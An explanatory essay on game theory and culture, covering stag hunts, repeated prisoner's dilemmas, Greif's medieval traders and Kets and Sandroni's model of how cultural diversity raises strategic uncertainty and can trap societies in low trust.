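# Culture as shared cognition and strategic uncertainty: can cultural diversity trap societies in low trust?

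## What would it mean for a society to be trapped in low trust?

Economists and political scientists often use "trust" to mean an expectation that other people will cooperate even when they could gain by cheating. Some societies have much more trust than others. A society is trapped in low trust when that low trust prevents the experiences that would raise it. People who expect strangers to cheat them avoid strangers, so they never meet the honest ones.

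Kets and Sandroni (2021) argued in *A Theory of Strategic Uncertainty and Cultural Diversity* that culturally diverse societies may get trapped in low trust. They assumed that people find it harder to guess the first thoughts of someone from another culture, and worked out the consequences with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They did not assume that members of different cultural groups dislike each other or want different things.

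### Two hunters

The simplest game that calls for trust comes from a story of Rousseau's. In the version in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001), two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hunting hare has an expected payoff of 3, whatever the other hunter does. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. A hunter who switched to hare would get 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who alone switched to stag would get 0 instead of 3. These are the only equilibria, apart from those in which people choose at random.

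Both hunters would rather be in the stag equilibrium, but each hunter's best choice depends on what they believe the other will do. If a hunter believes the other will hunt stag with probability *m*, hunting stag is worth 4*m* on average, against a certain 3 for hare, so stag is the better choice only if *m* is above three-quarters. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from stag and so hunts hare. The payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 don't determine *m*, so two pairs of equally sensible hunters with the same payoffs can end up in different equilibria, one pair expecting stag and the other expecting hare, and both pairs' expectations will be correct. Skyrms wrote that rational players "need a measure of trust" to reach the better outcome.

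The three-quarters threshold is the game's risk parameter, ρ, the share of others whom a person must expect to cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile. The hunters know exactly what a stag is worth but not what the other will do, which economists call strategic uncertainty. The advantage of stag over hare, 4*m* − 3, grows as *m* grows. When an action becomes more attractive as more people take it, the game has strategic complementarity, and such games usually have several equilibria.

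Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium people play. Kets and Sandroni (2020), in the working-paper version of their article, complained that traditional game theorists skip this question. Those theorists assume that players reach some equilibrium, so they cannot explain why some societies coordinate on better equilibria than others do. The assumption also hides miscoordination, one of the two ways a stag hunt can go wrong, in which one hunter goes for stag while the other goes for hare, and the stag hunter gets nothing. The other way is inefficient lock-in, in which both hunters settle for hare even though they would do better if they both went for stag.

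### Repeated dealings

In many dealings, people have no safe fallback and gain most by cheating. The standard model for such dealings is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each either cooperate or defect. In Skyrms's numbers, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Each person therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a single meeting. Trust cannot help, because even someone certain that the other will cooperate does better by defecting.

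Things change once the two expect to meet again. Suppose that after every round there is a 0.6 probability of another. This number works as a discount factor, written δ, which measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. A low δ can stand for impatience or for a relationship that may soon end, and the arithmetic is the same. Now a player can make cooperation conditional. The best-known way is the grim-trigger strategy: cooperate until the other defects, then always defect. If the only alternative is to defect in every round from the start, a player can expect these totals over the whole relationship:

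| Your strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 7.5 | 4 |
| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

Two grim-trigger players each get 3 in every round, for a weighted total of 7.5 (3 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.36 × 3 + ...). Someone who always defects against a grim-trigger partner gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for a weighted total of 7, while the partner's total is 4. Two players who always defect total 5 each.

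Grim trigger is thus the better reply to grim trigger, by half a point, and defection is the better reply to defection, by a full point. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. Its risk parameter is two-thirds: a player should try to cooperate only if more than two in three partners are likely to do the same. (If the probability of another round falls below one half, even a partner who is sure to cooperate is worth cheating, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears.)

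More patience makes cooperation easier. The required share drops from two-thirds to one-ninth when δ is 0.9, and to about 1 percent when δ is 0.99. It never reaches zero, so always defecting remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. Cooperating with a partner who always defects loses a point in that round and gains nothing later. At δ = 0.9, grim trigger earns 19 against such a partner, while always defecting earns 20.

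Partial cooperation can also be stable. Maskin (2010), in *Culture, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, described a pair who cooperate only in every other round. Each is ready to punish any break in the pattern, so neither has a reason to stop. The Folk Theorem, a general result in game theory, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain essentially any level of cooperation, from none to complete. Maskin, who regards a society's culture as the collection of social norms in force there, called this result frustrating. Both "always cooperate with cooperators" and "never cooperate with anyone" can be stable norms.

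### When a bad equilibrium is also a trap

Nobody can profitably leave a bad equilibrium on their own, but that isn't enough to make it last. Two firms might exchange files in an outdated format, each knowing that the other would be glad to change. Neither gains by switching alone, but they can solve the problem by phoning to agree on a date. The definition of equilibrium covers only what one person would gain by acting differently while everyone else carries on as before, not how beliefs might change. Skyrms argues that for hare hunters to become stag hunters, each must change her beliefs about what the other will do, and that game theory based on rational choice explains little about how or why that would happen.

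A society is trapped in low trust when something keeps its members' pessimistic beliefs from changing. Imagine a town whose residents play the repeated game above, with its threshold of two-thirds. Four in five would willingly use grim trigger if they expected enough others to do so, but each expects only half of the rest to cooperate. So everyone defects, sees only defection, and comes to expect it. From then on, the residents predict their neighbors' behavior correctly every day. They are wrong only about what their neighbors would do if they had grounds for trust. To correct that belief, they would need to see others cooperate, but no one cooperates in this equilibrium.

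Suppose a few optimists, a tenth of the town, try grim trigger while everyone else defects, and people meet at random. The optimists average 4.35 and the defectors 5.2, so if residents copy whoever is doing well, grim trigger dies out. Maskin reached the opposite result for a population of defectors, because he counted only the long-run average payoff, which a single betrayal does not lower. Conditional cooperators then do as well as defectors when they meet defectors and better when they meet each other, so they spread. Skyrms and Robin Pemantle found another way out. If individuals can quickly learn whom to deal with, stag hunters find one another and prosper, and the hare hunters start to imitate them. Mutual defection (or hare hunting) is an equilibrium in all of these settings but a trap in only some of them, depending on how much a betrayal hurts and who meets whom.

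Before Kets and Sandroni's work, *Social Capital as Good Culture* (Guiso, Zingales and Sapienza, 2007) had modeled how a society can be trapped in low trust. In the model, parents pass on to their children beliefs about how far to trust others. These beliefs tend to be too cautious, which can keep a whole society in a low-trust equilibrium. A large enough rise in the rewards of trusting can move the society out of that equilibrium, and trust stays higher even if the rise is temporary.

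How big a push a society needs to escape low trust depends on where it starts. Galindo-Silva (2026), in *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment*, made this precise for a different problem, in which members of a group stop questioning routines. In his model, a group can inherit a state where recovery is impossible, a state where it is assured, or a state where it depends on what people expect to happen. The same three cases may well exist for low trust. "Trapped" fairly describes a society that cannot recover, and perhaps also one whose recovery depends on expectations.

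### Culture as shared beliefs

Culture could enter the stag hunt in more than one place. It could mean shared preferences. Suppose the hunters come from two peoples, and one of these doesn't care for venison and values its share of a stag at 2. Its hunters will take the sure hare every time, with any partner, however well they know that partner. Culture could also mean group identity, the sense of who "we" are. If hunters get an extra point of satisfaction from bringing down a stag with one of their own, the threshold falls from three-quarters to three-fifths with a partner from the same group and stays at three-quarters with an outsider.

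Kets and Sandroni set both possibilities aside. In their model, group membership has no effect on payoffs, so everyone faces the same 4, 3 and 0 with every partner, and only expectations differ. A hunter might be 80 percent sure that a partner from home will hunt stag, but 70 percent sure of a partner from elsewhere. Since the threshold is 75 percent, that hunter goes for stag with the partner from home and for hare with the outsider. The hunter bears the outsider no ill will, though an onlooker would probably call this prejudice. Kets and Sandroni suggest that some of what researchers have taken for a dislike of mixing may be uncertainty of this kind.

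A shared culture makes people more certain of what others will do, but not necessarily more optimistic. The 80 percent could just as well have been confidence that the partner from home will hunt *hare*. Accounts based on identity predict that people who care about members of their own group should find it easier to escape an inefficient lock-in when they deal with each other, a prediction that Kets and Sandroni take from Chen and Chen (2011). In Kets and Sandroni's own model, diverse societies have less lock-in, because people who cannot rely on a common reading of the situation pay more attention to the payoffs. The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Making behavior more predictable ought to help if people distrust outsiders because they cannot predict them, but not if they simply dislike them.

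### The argument in four links

The case that diversity can trap a society in low trust runs as follows.

1. Shared mental models, meaning common ways of reading a situation that tell people what to notice and what to expect of others, select the equilibrium.
2. Cultural diversity means that fewer people share such a model, which raises strategic uncertainty.
3. Strategic uncertainty discourages cooperation in repeated dealings.
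4. Cooperation that fails, or that nobody attempts, keeps trust low.

Kets and Sandroni's model formalizes earlier observations. Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that when a game has several equilibria, which one comes about may depend on who the players are and what they know about one another. Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer wrote in 1997 that people in diverse societies are less likely to share expectations about behavior, which makes agreements that rely on mutual trust harder to reach. *Challenging Conformity* (Kets and Sandroni, 2015), an early version of the paper, dealt with a manager deciding how mixed a team should be. By July 2020 the paper had a new title and covered the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the low-trust trap. The *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2021.

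The links are not equally strong. Kets and Sandroni assume, with support from psychology, that diverse societies have greater uncertainty. They derive the drop in cooperation from their model, but only for societies where initial trust is low or the loss from being cheated is very large. In other societies in the model, diversity can raise cooperation. They suggest the last link, which creates the trap, but do not model it. They reason that if failed attempts at cooperation reduce initial trust, diverse societies may get stuck while homogeneous ones build trust, and small initial differences may grow. They leave the joint evolution of beliefs and behavior to later research.

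The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in 2007 that unease about diversity is likely to fade as people become familiar with members of other groups. Kets and Sandroni reply that useful familiarity comes from cooperating, and that people who fear that a partner will not reciprocate may never start cooperating.

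## How can shared mental models decide which equilibrium a society reaches?

The hunters in Skyrms's stag hunt can't tell from the payoffs what to expect of each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that people in this position look for a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them for reasons that may have little to do with payoffs. Two friends without phones who lose each other at a fair might both walk back to the entrance because each expects the other to think of it first, even though the Ferris wheel would be just as good a place to meet.

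This fails if the entrance stands out to only one of them, perhaps because the other comes from a town where lost people stay put. Two friends from that town would meet, since both would wait where they last saw each other.

The economist David Kreps applied this kind of reasoning to firms in 1990. Two firms might face the same repeated game and settle into different equilibria, one more productive than the other, because each firm's staff have their own shared understanding of how people there do things. Roger Myerson (2004) also treated culture as a device that selects an equilibrium. Arthur Denzau and Douglass North (1994) used the term "shared mental models" for what the members of a culture have in common. *What situation is this?* (Gibbons, LiCalzi and Warglien, 2017) quotes their description of what past generations leave their descendants, "a culturally provided set of categories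 and priors." Categories are the types into which people sort the situations they meet, and priors are the expectations they hold before they meet a particular partner. Either one could decide which equilibrium a society reaches.

### Two groups of medieval traders

The best-known historical case concerns priors. The economic historian Avner Greif compared two groups of Mediterranean merchants in a 1994 article and again in a 2006 book chapter, *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories*. The Maghribis were Jewish traders from the Muslim world, active in the eleventh century, and the Genoese, from Christian Italy, became prominent in the twelfth. Both groups sailed the same waters with similar ships and goods, and both wanted to hire agents to sell those goods abroad. An agent in Palermo could easily report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. A merchant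 who expected this would not hire him, leaving both worse off.

In Greif's model, a merchant can keep an agent honest by paying him enough that he would rather keep the job than steal. The wage required depends on what happens to an agent who steals. Under what Greif calls individualistic beliefs, the victim fires the thief, but other merchants hire him as readily as anyone else. This is bilateral enforcement, since it involves only the two parties to the deal. Under collectivist beliefs, no merchant in the group will ever hire the thief again.

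Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an agent can steal 10 in a season and has a discount factor of 0.9. Each season, war or some other accident has a one-in-five chance of ending even a good working relationship. An unemployed honest agent has an even chance of finding a job each season and earns nothing while he waits. A merchant makes 6 a season alone, or 15 before wages with an honest agent.

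| | Only the victim punishes | Everyone punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest wage that keeps an agent honest | 6.40 | 1.16 |
| Lowest wage that keeps a known thief honest | 6.40 | 2.80 |
| Merchant's profit with an honest agent | 8.60 | 13.84 |

At a wage of 6.40, working honestly is worth 55 to the agent over the years. If he steals, he gets 10 and then looks for work, with prospects worth another 45, so he gains nothing by stealing. If everyone punishes thieves, a job worth only 10 is enough to deter him, because he will earn nothing after he steals the 10.

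The second row shows why merchants would punish a man who never robbed them. If merchants expect others to avoid a known thief, he needs a higher wage to stay honest, because he has no reputation to protect and no one else will hire him if he loses his job through bad luck. Each merchant therefore avoids him out of self-interest. If merchants instead expect others to ignore his past, he costs no more than anyone else and they have no reason to ask about it. Both expectations are self-fulfilling. Agents are honest in both equilibria, so no theft occurs, and the beliefs differ only about how people would respond if one did.

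The equilibrium with the lower wage supports trade better. If an agent brought in 12 instead of 15, a merchant paying 1.16 would still hire one, but a merchant paying 6.40 would do better without one. In practice, an agent who stole capital could also use it to become a merchant himself, which would push the Genoese wage even higher. Greif argues that this is why Genoa needed courts to limit what agents could steal.

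Greif traces each group's equilibrium to its background. The Maghribis had migrated from Iraq to Tunisia and kept in touch with one another, and both Jewish and Muslim teaching stressed that members of a community answer for each other. Genoa was filling up with immigrants who had no common network, and its Christian, feudal culture put more weight on the individual. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and Greif concedes that the records do not favor any particular theory of equilibrium selection.

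The model predicts that under collectivist beliefs, merchants will hire one another as agents. A merchant makes an especially reliable agent because if he steals, his own agents can rob him without fear of punishment. Greif found 119 Maghribi traders who appear more than once in a set of 175 letters, and almost 70 percent of them worked both as merchants and as agents. Of 190 Genoese trading families who appear more than once in one notary's register, only 21 percent did both.

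### What happened when new ports opened

Military and political changes then let both groups trade in places they could not reach before. A merchant could send someone from home or hire a local, who would know the market better and would not have to move.

A collectivist merchant who considered hiring a local had to judge whether the man's own community would punish him for stealing from a foreigner. Suppose the merchant thinks there is an even chance that they would overlook it. With the numbers above, the wage that keeps the local honest rises from 1.16 to 2.31, so the merchant will hire him only if his local knowledge is worth at least 1.15 more per season than a fellow Maghribi's. An individualistic merchant among other individualistic merchants pays 6.40 either way, because nobody expects a community to punish anyone, so he will hire the local for even a small advantage.

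The Maghribis sent their own people to the new trading centers, and the emigrants' descendants kept working together for generations. They did not hire other Jewish traders as agents, even when they thought doing so would be very profitable if the agents stayed honest. The Genoese, by contrast, entrusted at least 18 percent of the funds they sent abroad through agents to non-Genoese, according to a register covering 1155 to 1164.

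In Greif's model, the Maghribis kept to themselves because they were unsure how another community would respond to a theft, and this uncertainty made dealing with outsiders less worthwhile. Nobody in the model dislikes outsiders. Kets and Sandroni later proposed a similar mechanism, but Greif's applies only to groups that rely on collective punishment.

The two groups also built different institutions. When the ruler of Sicily mistreated some Maghribi traders around 1050, they organized an embargo by letter, and a tax they objected to was gone the following year. In Genoa, the authorities prosecuted merchants who broke an embargo. Merchants have less need for collective punishment once their city has courts and written contracts, so an early difference in beliefs could become more entrenched over time.

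### The dispute over the letters

Most of what historians know about the Maghribis comes from papers left in a storeroom attached to a synagogue in Old Cairo. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reexamined these papers and concluded that the system of collective punishment never existed.

They found Maghribis registering partnerships, certifying accounts and pursuing debts in Jewish and Muslim courts. They also found many partnerships with Muslims, which should have been impossible if only the threat from fellow Maghribis kept agents honest. And they doubted that news moved fast enough for the whole group to punish anyone, since two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died.

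Edwards and Ogilvie's sharpest criticism concerned the direct evidence, which they counted as five cases. Greif had written that merchants as far away as Sicily broke off dealings with Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem, after someone accused him of embezzling a Maghribi's money. Edwards and Ogilvie printed a translation of Abun's 1055 letter, in which he complains bitterly of rumors but describes only one person, a merchant in Old Cairo, as having stopped answering him. He doesn't mention anyone in Sicily, and he refers to what people had heard in court. Within four years he was doing business with the Old Cairo merchant again. Other letters show traders worrying about their honor, but a trader might worry about losing one or a few valuable partners without fearing that everyone would shun him.

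Greif (2008), in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, replied that courts played only a marginal part in keeping agents honest, and that his critics kept citing legal actions that had nothing to do with trade. In the 2011 version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie still denied that a coalition had existed, but accepted that some traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, kept his main contrast between the Maghribis, among whom collective reputation was particularly important, and the Genoese, among whom courts and bilateral reputation were. He also quoted his critics as now saying that the surviving papers are too unrepresentative to show how much legal mechanisms mattered.

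By then both sides agreed that the Maghribis used courts as well as reputation, but they disagreed about how much the traders relied on each. The model doesn't depend on the answer, since it shows only that two groups with the same payoffs *could* reach different equilibria because they expect different things. The many economists who cite the Maghribis tend to be too confident that this actually happened. Maghribi beliefs explain less of the traders' cooperation if courts in Cairo and Palermo enforced many of their agreements.

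### Sorting situations into types

Greif's traders all know what game they are playing, but Gibbons and colleagues consider people who must first decide what kind of situation they are in.

In their model, two partners face an endless variety of encounters, each with two features. One is the probability that the partners' interests coincide. The other is how much they stand to gain when their interests coincide, relative to what is at stake when they conflict. Both features range from 0 to 1. People who could see them exactly should cooperate when the two add up to more than 1 and compete otherwise. But nobody can distinguish so many encounters, so the partners register each feature only as "high" or "low." This gives them four types of situation, and they treat all encounters of the same type alike.

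They always cooperate if both features look high and compete if both look low. In mixed cases, their choice depends on the cutoff between high and low. With a cutoff of 0.55, "high" features average 0.775 and "low" ones 0.275, which add up to 1.05, so cooperating makes sense. With a cutoff of 0.45, the averages add up to only 0.95, so competing makes sense.

The pair with the cutoff of 0.55 earn about 0.41 per encounter on average, while the pair with 0.45 earn 0.14. Partners who saw every encounter exactly would earn 0.33. Gibbons and colleagues call the first result a fog of cooperation and the second a fog of conflict. The fog can help because the partners group some prisoner's dilemmas with more promising encounters, and so cooperate where people who saw the situation exactly would cheat each other.

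Gradual improvement may not work here. If the second pair move their cutoff from 0.45 to 0.49, their earnings fall from 0.14 to 0.08, because fewer encounters strike them as promising on both counts. At 0.51 they switch to cooperating in mixed cases, and their earnings rise to 0.43. A leader trying to change how people see things could therefore give up just before earnings rose.

Repeating the game can reverse the ranking of the two pairs. With a discount factor of 0.8, the pair with the cutoff of 0.45 can sustain cooperation in every encounter and earn the maximum of 0.5, but the pair with the cutoff of 0.55 cannot. The first pair has more to lose from a betrayal because its payoff would fall back to 0.14 if cooperation broke down. Partners who saw every encounter exactly would need a discount factor of at least 0.96 to cooperate every time.

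The model also fills a gap in Kreps's account of firms. If a struggling firm is simply in a worse equilibrium of a game that its staff understand, they must know that a better one exists, and it is unclear why they don't try to reach it. In the model of Gibbons and colleagues, the staff are already playing the best equilibrium they can see. If they visited a more successful firm, they would be baffled to see people cooperating in what looked like a prisoner's dilemma. This is a theoretical possibility, and the paper's example is more an illustration of it than a test: other firms have had difficulty copying Toyota's dealings with its suppliers. The model also gives both partners the same cutoffs, so it leaves out the case that matters most for a diverse society, in which partners have different cutoffs.

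### Habits that carry over

People may also apply habits from one situation to another even when they can tell the two apart. In *Can Game(s) Theory Explain Culture?*, Bednar and Page (2005) imagined two communities that fish from two-person boats, each with one man and one woman. Landing a large fish takes two people, while landing a small one takes only one. The partners get 4 each if both go for large fish and 2 each if both go for small fish. If only one goes for large fish, that person gets −2 and the other gets 6. Both communities play this prisoner's dilemma repeatedly.

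The first community also gathers fruit. Bananas are hard work but nourishing, mangos are easy to pick, and partners share what they gather. If both choose the same fruit, they get 2 each. If they choose different fruit, the banana gatherer gets −2 and the mango picker gets 10. The best plan is to take turns, for an average of 4 each. The habit of copying the partner's last choice works for both fishing and gathering. It keeps both people fishing for large fish, and it makes them alternate between fruits if they start with different ones.

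In the second community's other activity, the men do best by acting selfishly whatever the women do, so the women do best by cooperating with men who never cooperate. That habit is incompatible with treating people as they treat you, and Bednar and Page gave their simulated people only enough mental capacity for one or the other. So both sexes fish selfishly and get 2 each instead of 4, though they have the same boats and fish as the first community.

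In Bednar and Page's study, the simulated people could play any one of the six games optimally. They could play both games optimally in nine of the fifteen possible pairs, and all three in only five of the twenty possible sets of three.

If real people are anything like this, distrust in one part of life may come from experience in another. Some evidence supports this. Bednar and Page point to experiments in fifteen small-scale societies, where people whose daily work requires cooperation, such as whale hunters, tended to play more cooperatively. In laboratory work by Grimm and Mengel (2012), cited by Gibbons and colleagues, people carried what they learned in one game into others. The laboratory result is more direct evidence, because whale hunters may differ from other people in many ways besides their work.

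### What if the payoffs change?

Suppose the value of a stag in Skyrms's game rises from 4 to 30. A hunter now needs to be only 10 percent sure that a partner will hunt stag, instead of 75 percent, before stag becomes the better choice. Surely some hare hunters would switch. But both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, and if culture alone determines which equilibrium a society reaches, a society that hunted hare before could keep doing so. A government could not use such a theory to predict whether a subsidy for stag hunting would work.

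Kets and Sandroni's main objection to Kreps and Myerson is that culture as a selection device cannot be used to predict how behavior will change when, say, the equilibrium that people are not playing becomes more attractive. They accept that it can help to explain why similar societies behave differently. They extend the objection to Greif, arguing that even a historian who knows exactly which equilibrium a society was in can predict a change only if the set of possible equilibria changes.

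That objection seems a little hard on Greif. His collectivist merchants do respond to payoffs, since they will hire outsiders once the gain is large enough. He gets this result by assuming that people start from their old beliefs when they work out what to do in new circumstances. Still, the objection holds in that he offers no general account of when a change in payoffs would move a group from individualistic to collectivist beliefs.

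Researchers who study cultural change as a form of evolution offer another answer. Henrich (2021), in *Game Theory in Cultural Evolution*, suggests that economists regard multiple equilibria as a "bug" in their models, while his own field regards them as a "feature" because societies do settle into different patterns. Over the long run, groups with more productive patterns tend to win wars and attract migrants and imitators, so payoffs still matter. But this process selects among whole societies, perhaps over many generations, and it helps little in predicting what people in one society will do next year if a stag becomes more valuable.

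In Kets and Sandroni's model, culture has a smaller role, supplying only a person's first impulse. People then reason about the payoffs and what others are likely to do, revising their choice until further reasoning no longer changes it. A hunter whose first impulse is to hunt hare may still end up hunting stag if the stag is valuable enough. How valuable it has to be depends on how confident hunters are that others share their first impulse.

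## How does cultural diversity raise strategic uncertainty?

Suppose people in a valley hunt with whomever they meet. Each hunter gets 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and nothing for hunting stag alone, as in Skyrms's stag hunt. The hunters belong to two cultural groups, a majority A and a minority B, and B makes up a share β of the population. The valley is homogeneous when β is zero and most diverse when β is one half.

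In Kets and Sandroni's model, each hunter starts with an impulse, a private inclination toward stag or hare that comes before any thought about payoffs. The impulse is a clue to what other people are inclined to do, but it doesn't change what a stag is worth to the hunter. This idea follows psychologists' work on theory of mind, the ability to take another person's point of view. According to that work, people first consult their own reaction and assume others react the same way, then correct this guess by slower reasoning.

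### What an impulse reveals

An action is culturally salient for a group when most of its members have an impulse to take it. For example, stag might be salient for group A because a feast is coming and everyone in the group has been hearing stories about stags. In the basic model, stag and hare are equally likely to be salient for a group, and nobody can observe which one is. Hunters know only their own impulse and the strength of their culture, *q*, which is the share of a group whose impulse matches its salient action. The value of *q* lies between one half and 1.

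Suppose *q* is 0.9. A hunter with an impulse to hunt stag concludes that there is a 90 percent chance that stag is salient for her group. If it is, nine in ten of the group share her impulse, and if it isn't, only one in ten do. On average she expects 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of her group to feel as she does. In general, this share is

Qin = *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

Her impulse says less about the other group. How much less depends on the cultural distance, *d*, which runs from 0 to 1. One way to picture it is that, with probability *d*, a separate coin toss determines which action is salient for the other group, and otherwise both groups have the same salient action. When there is a separate toss, her own impulse is no guide, and she can expect only half of the other group to share it. The share of the other group that she expects to have her impulse is therefore

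Qout = *d*/2 + (1 − *d*)Qin.

If *d* is 0.8, this comes to 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.564, which is not much better than a coin toss.

Two groups can differ culturally without being culturally distant in this sense. If members of group B reliably had the opposite impulse to members of group A, each group could predict the other very well by assuming the reverse of its own reaction. The model excludes that case because Qout never falls below one half. The distance it describes is closer to an example in Kets and Sandroni (2015). The French generally communicate less directly than Americans but criticize more directly, so an American used to French tact may still be taken aback by a French reviewer.

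In a homogeneous valley, two people who meet at random have the same impulse with probability 0.82. In an evenly split valley, half of all meetings are between members of different groups, so the probability falls to 0.692, the average of 0.82 and 0.564. This drop measures the increase in strategic uncertainty, and it depends on the strength of the cultures as well as the distance between them. If *q* were only 0.6, Qin would be 0.52 and Qout 0.504, so mixing the groups would make almost no difference, because people could hardly predict even their own group.

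### From impulse to choice

At level 0 of the reasoning process, hunters follow their impulses. At level 1, each hunter asks what would be best if everyone else did that. In the homogeneous valley, a hunter with a stag impulse expects 82 percent of the others to hunt stag. Stag is therefore worth 4 × 0.82 = 3.28 to her on average, so she prefers it to the guaranteed 3 from hare. A hunter with a hare impulse expects only 18 percent to hunt stag and stays with hare. No one's choice has changed from level 0, so higher levels produce the same choices. An introspective equilibrium is the set of choices that further reasoning no longer changes.

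In the evenly split valley, a hunter with a stag impulse expects only 69.2 percent of the others to hunt stag. Hunting stag is now worth 2.77 to her, so she switches to hare. Hunters with a hare impulse choose hare too. At level 2, everyone expects everyone else to hunt hare, so they all still choose hare. Nobody hunts stag, even though stag impulses are just as common in this valley as in the other.

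The same comparison works for any payoffs. A hunter with a stag impulse follows it if the share of hunters she expects to hunt stag is above the risk parameter ρ, and a hunter with a hare impulse follows it if the share he expects is below ρ. In the homogeneous valley, both follow their impulses when ρ is between 0.18 and 0.82. In the evenly split valley, they do so only when ρ is between 0.308 and 0.692. Outside these ranges, everyone makes the same choice, which depends on the payoffs and not on impulse.

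Keeping the hare at 3 and varying the value of a stag gives these results:

| Value of a stag | ρ | Homogeneous valley | Evenly split valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.86 | Everyone hunts hare | Everyone hunts hare |
| 4 | 0.75 | Hunters follow impulses | Everyone hunts hare |
| 6 | 0.50 | Hunters follow impulses | Hunters follow impulses |
| 12 | 0.25 | Hunters follow impulses | Everyone hunts stag |
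| 30 | 0.10 | Everyone hunts stag | Everyone hunts stag |

A stag must be worth about 16.7 in the homogeneous valley, but only about 9.7 in the split one, before a hunter whose first impulse is to hunt hare will switch to stag. When a stag is worth 6, hunters in both valleys follow their impulses, but two hunters who meet hunt different animals 31 percent of the time in the split valley and 18 percent of the time in the homogeneous one. Diversity can lead everyone to hunt hares (when a stag is worth 4) or stags (when it is worth 12), so responding more strongly to payoffs is not always an advantage.

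### How a small minority can change everyone's choice

When the groups are unequal in size, the second step of reasoning can matter. Suppose a stag is again worth 4 and group B is a fifth of the population. A member of group A with a stag impulse expects 76.9 percent of the valley to share it, just enough to justify hunting stag. A member of group B with the same impulse expects only 61.5 percent to share it, because he meets mostly outsiders. At level 1, all of group B hunts hare, while members of group A still follow their impulses.

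At level 2, the members of group A take this into account. The only stag hunters left are in group A, which is 80 percent of the population, and a member with a stag impulse expects 82 percent of the group to hunt stag. That is 65.6 percent of the valley, below the required 75 percent, so group A stops hunting stag too. With these numbers, a minority of about 9 percent is enough to stop everyone from hunting stag.

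The range of ρ in which anyone follows an impulse is narrowest, from 0.375 to 0.625, when the minority is about 24 percent of the population. Payoffs then have more influence than in an evenly split population, even though two random people are more likely to share an impulse (0.73 against 0.692). A minority of this size is large enough for its choices to affect the majority but too small for its members to rely on meeting one another. As the minority grows further, its members meet more people like themselves and have better reason to trust their impulses.

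These hunters respond to the valley as a whole. In Kets and Sandroni's 2015 version, people instead meet in pairs and know their partner's group, so they compare ρ directly with 0.82 or 0.564.

### Why the reasoning leads to one outcome

When a stag is worth 4, everyone hunting stag is still a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone hunting hare. The reasoning process leads to a single outcome because it always starts from the hunters' impulses and normally allows only one best choice at each step. The exceptions occur when some hunters are indifferent between the two choices, as they would be in the homogeneous valley if ρ were exactly 0.82. Kets and Sandroni therefore call the introspective equilibrium "essentially unique."

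The introspective equilibrium is also easy to reach. When everyone has the same preferences, the process ends at level 1 or 2 because of strategic complementarity. If some hunters give up on stag at level 1, stag becomes less attractive to everyone at level 2, so none of them go back to it. Kets and Sandroni proved that linear games and threshold games have an essentially unique introspective equilibrium. In linear games, such as this stag hunt with random partners, the incentive to take an action rises in proportion to the share of people taking it. In threshold games, an action such as joining a revolt is worthwhile only if enough people take it.

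Every introspective equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, in which people act on private signals that may be related and nobody gains by acting differently after seeing their own signal. Traffic lights are the usual example. A driver who sees green does best to go, knowing that cross traffic sees red. Impulses coordinate hunters in the homogeneous valley in the same way, though less reliably. Unlike drivers in a correlated equilibrium, who obey the lights, hunters can disregard their impulses, and those with a stag impulse do so in the evenly split valley.

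The result holds because, when the process comes to rest, each person's choice is a best response to what the others do, given what that person knows. Robert Aumann showed in 1987 that we should expect a correlated equilibrium when players are rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know this, and so on. The effects of diversity in the model therefore don't depend on anyone making a mistake.

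People who follow correlated impulses should coordinate better than people who choose at random but worse than people in a pure Nash equilibrium. *The Value of a Coordination Game* (Kets, Kager and Sandroni, 2021) cites an experiment by Mehta and colleagues (1994) in which players got 1 if they made the same choice and 0 otherwise, and one option had a label that stood out. The average payoff was 0.76, compared with 0.5 for random choice. This fits the model's prediction well, but one such result isn't enough to distinguish the model from other accounts of how people use labels.

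### Level-k models and global games

The process closely resembles the level-k models that behavioral economists use, in which a level-1 player best-responds to some simple level-0 rule, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. These models explain laboratory results that standard equilibrium analysis misses. One example, according to *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025), is bidders' failure to allow for the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction's winner to be someone who has overestimated the prize's value. Even where people learn their way to an equilibrium, the models help to predict which one they reach when the outcome depends on history, according to *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri.

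Level-k players stop reasoning after a few steps, while Kets and Sandroni let the reasoning continue until it settles. They don't claim that this is realistic, but want to show that their results are not due to people's limited ability to reason. Most of the results need only two steps anyway. In their view, the more important difference is that the level-k literature "has no room for culture." This seems too strong, because a level-k theorist can choose any level-0 rule, including one that differs between cultures. But the usual models do lack the step in which people treat their own first reaction as evidence about other people's.

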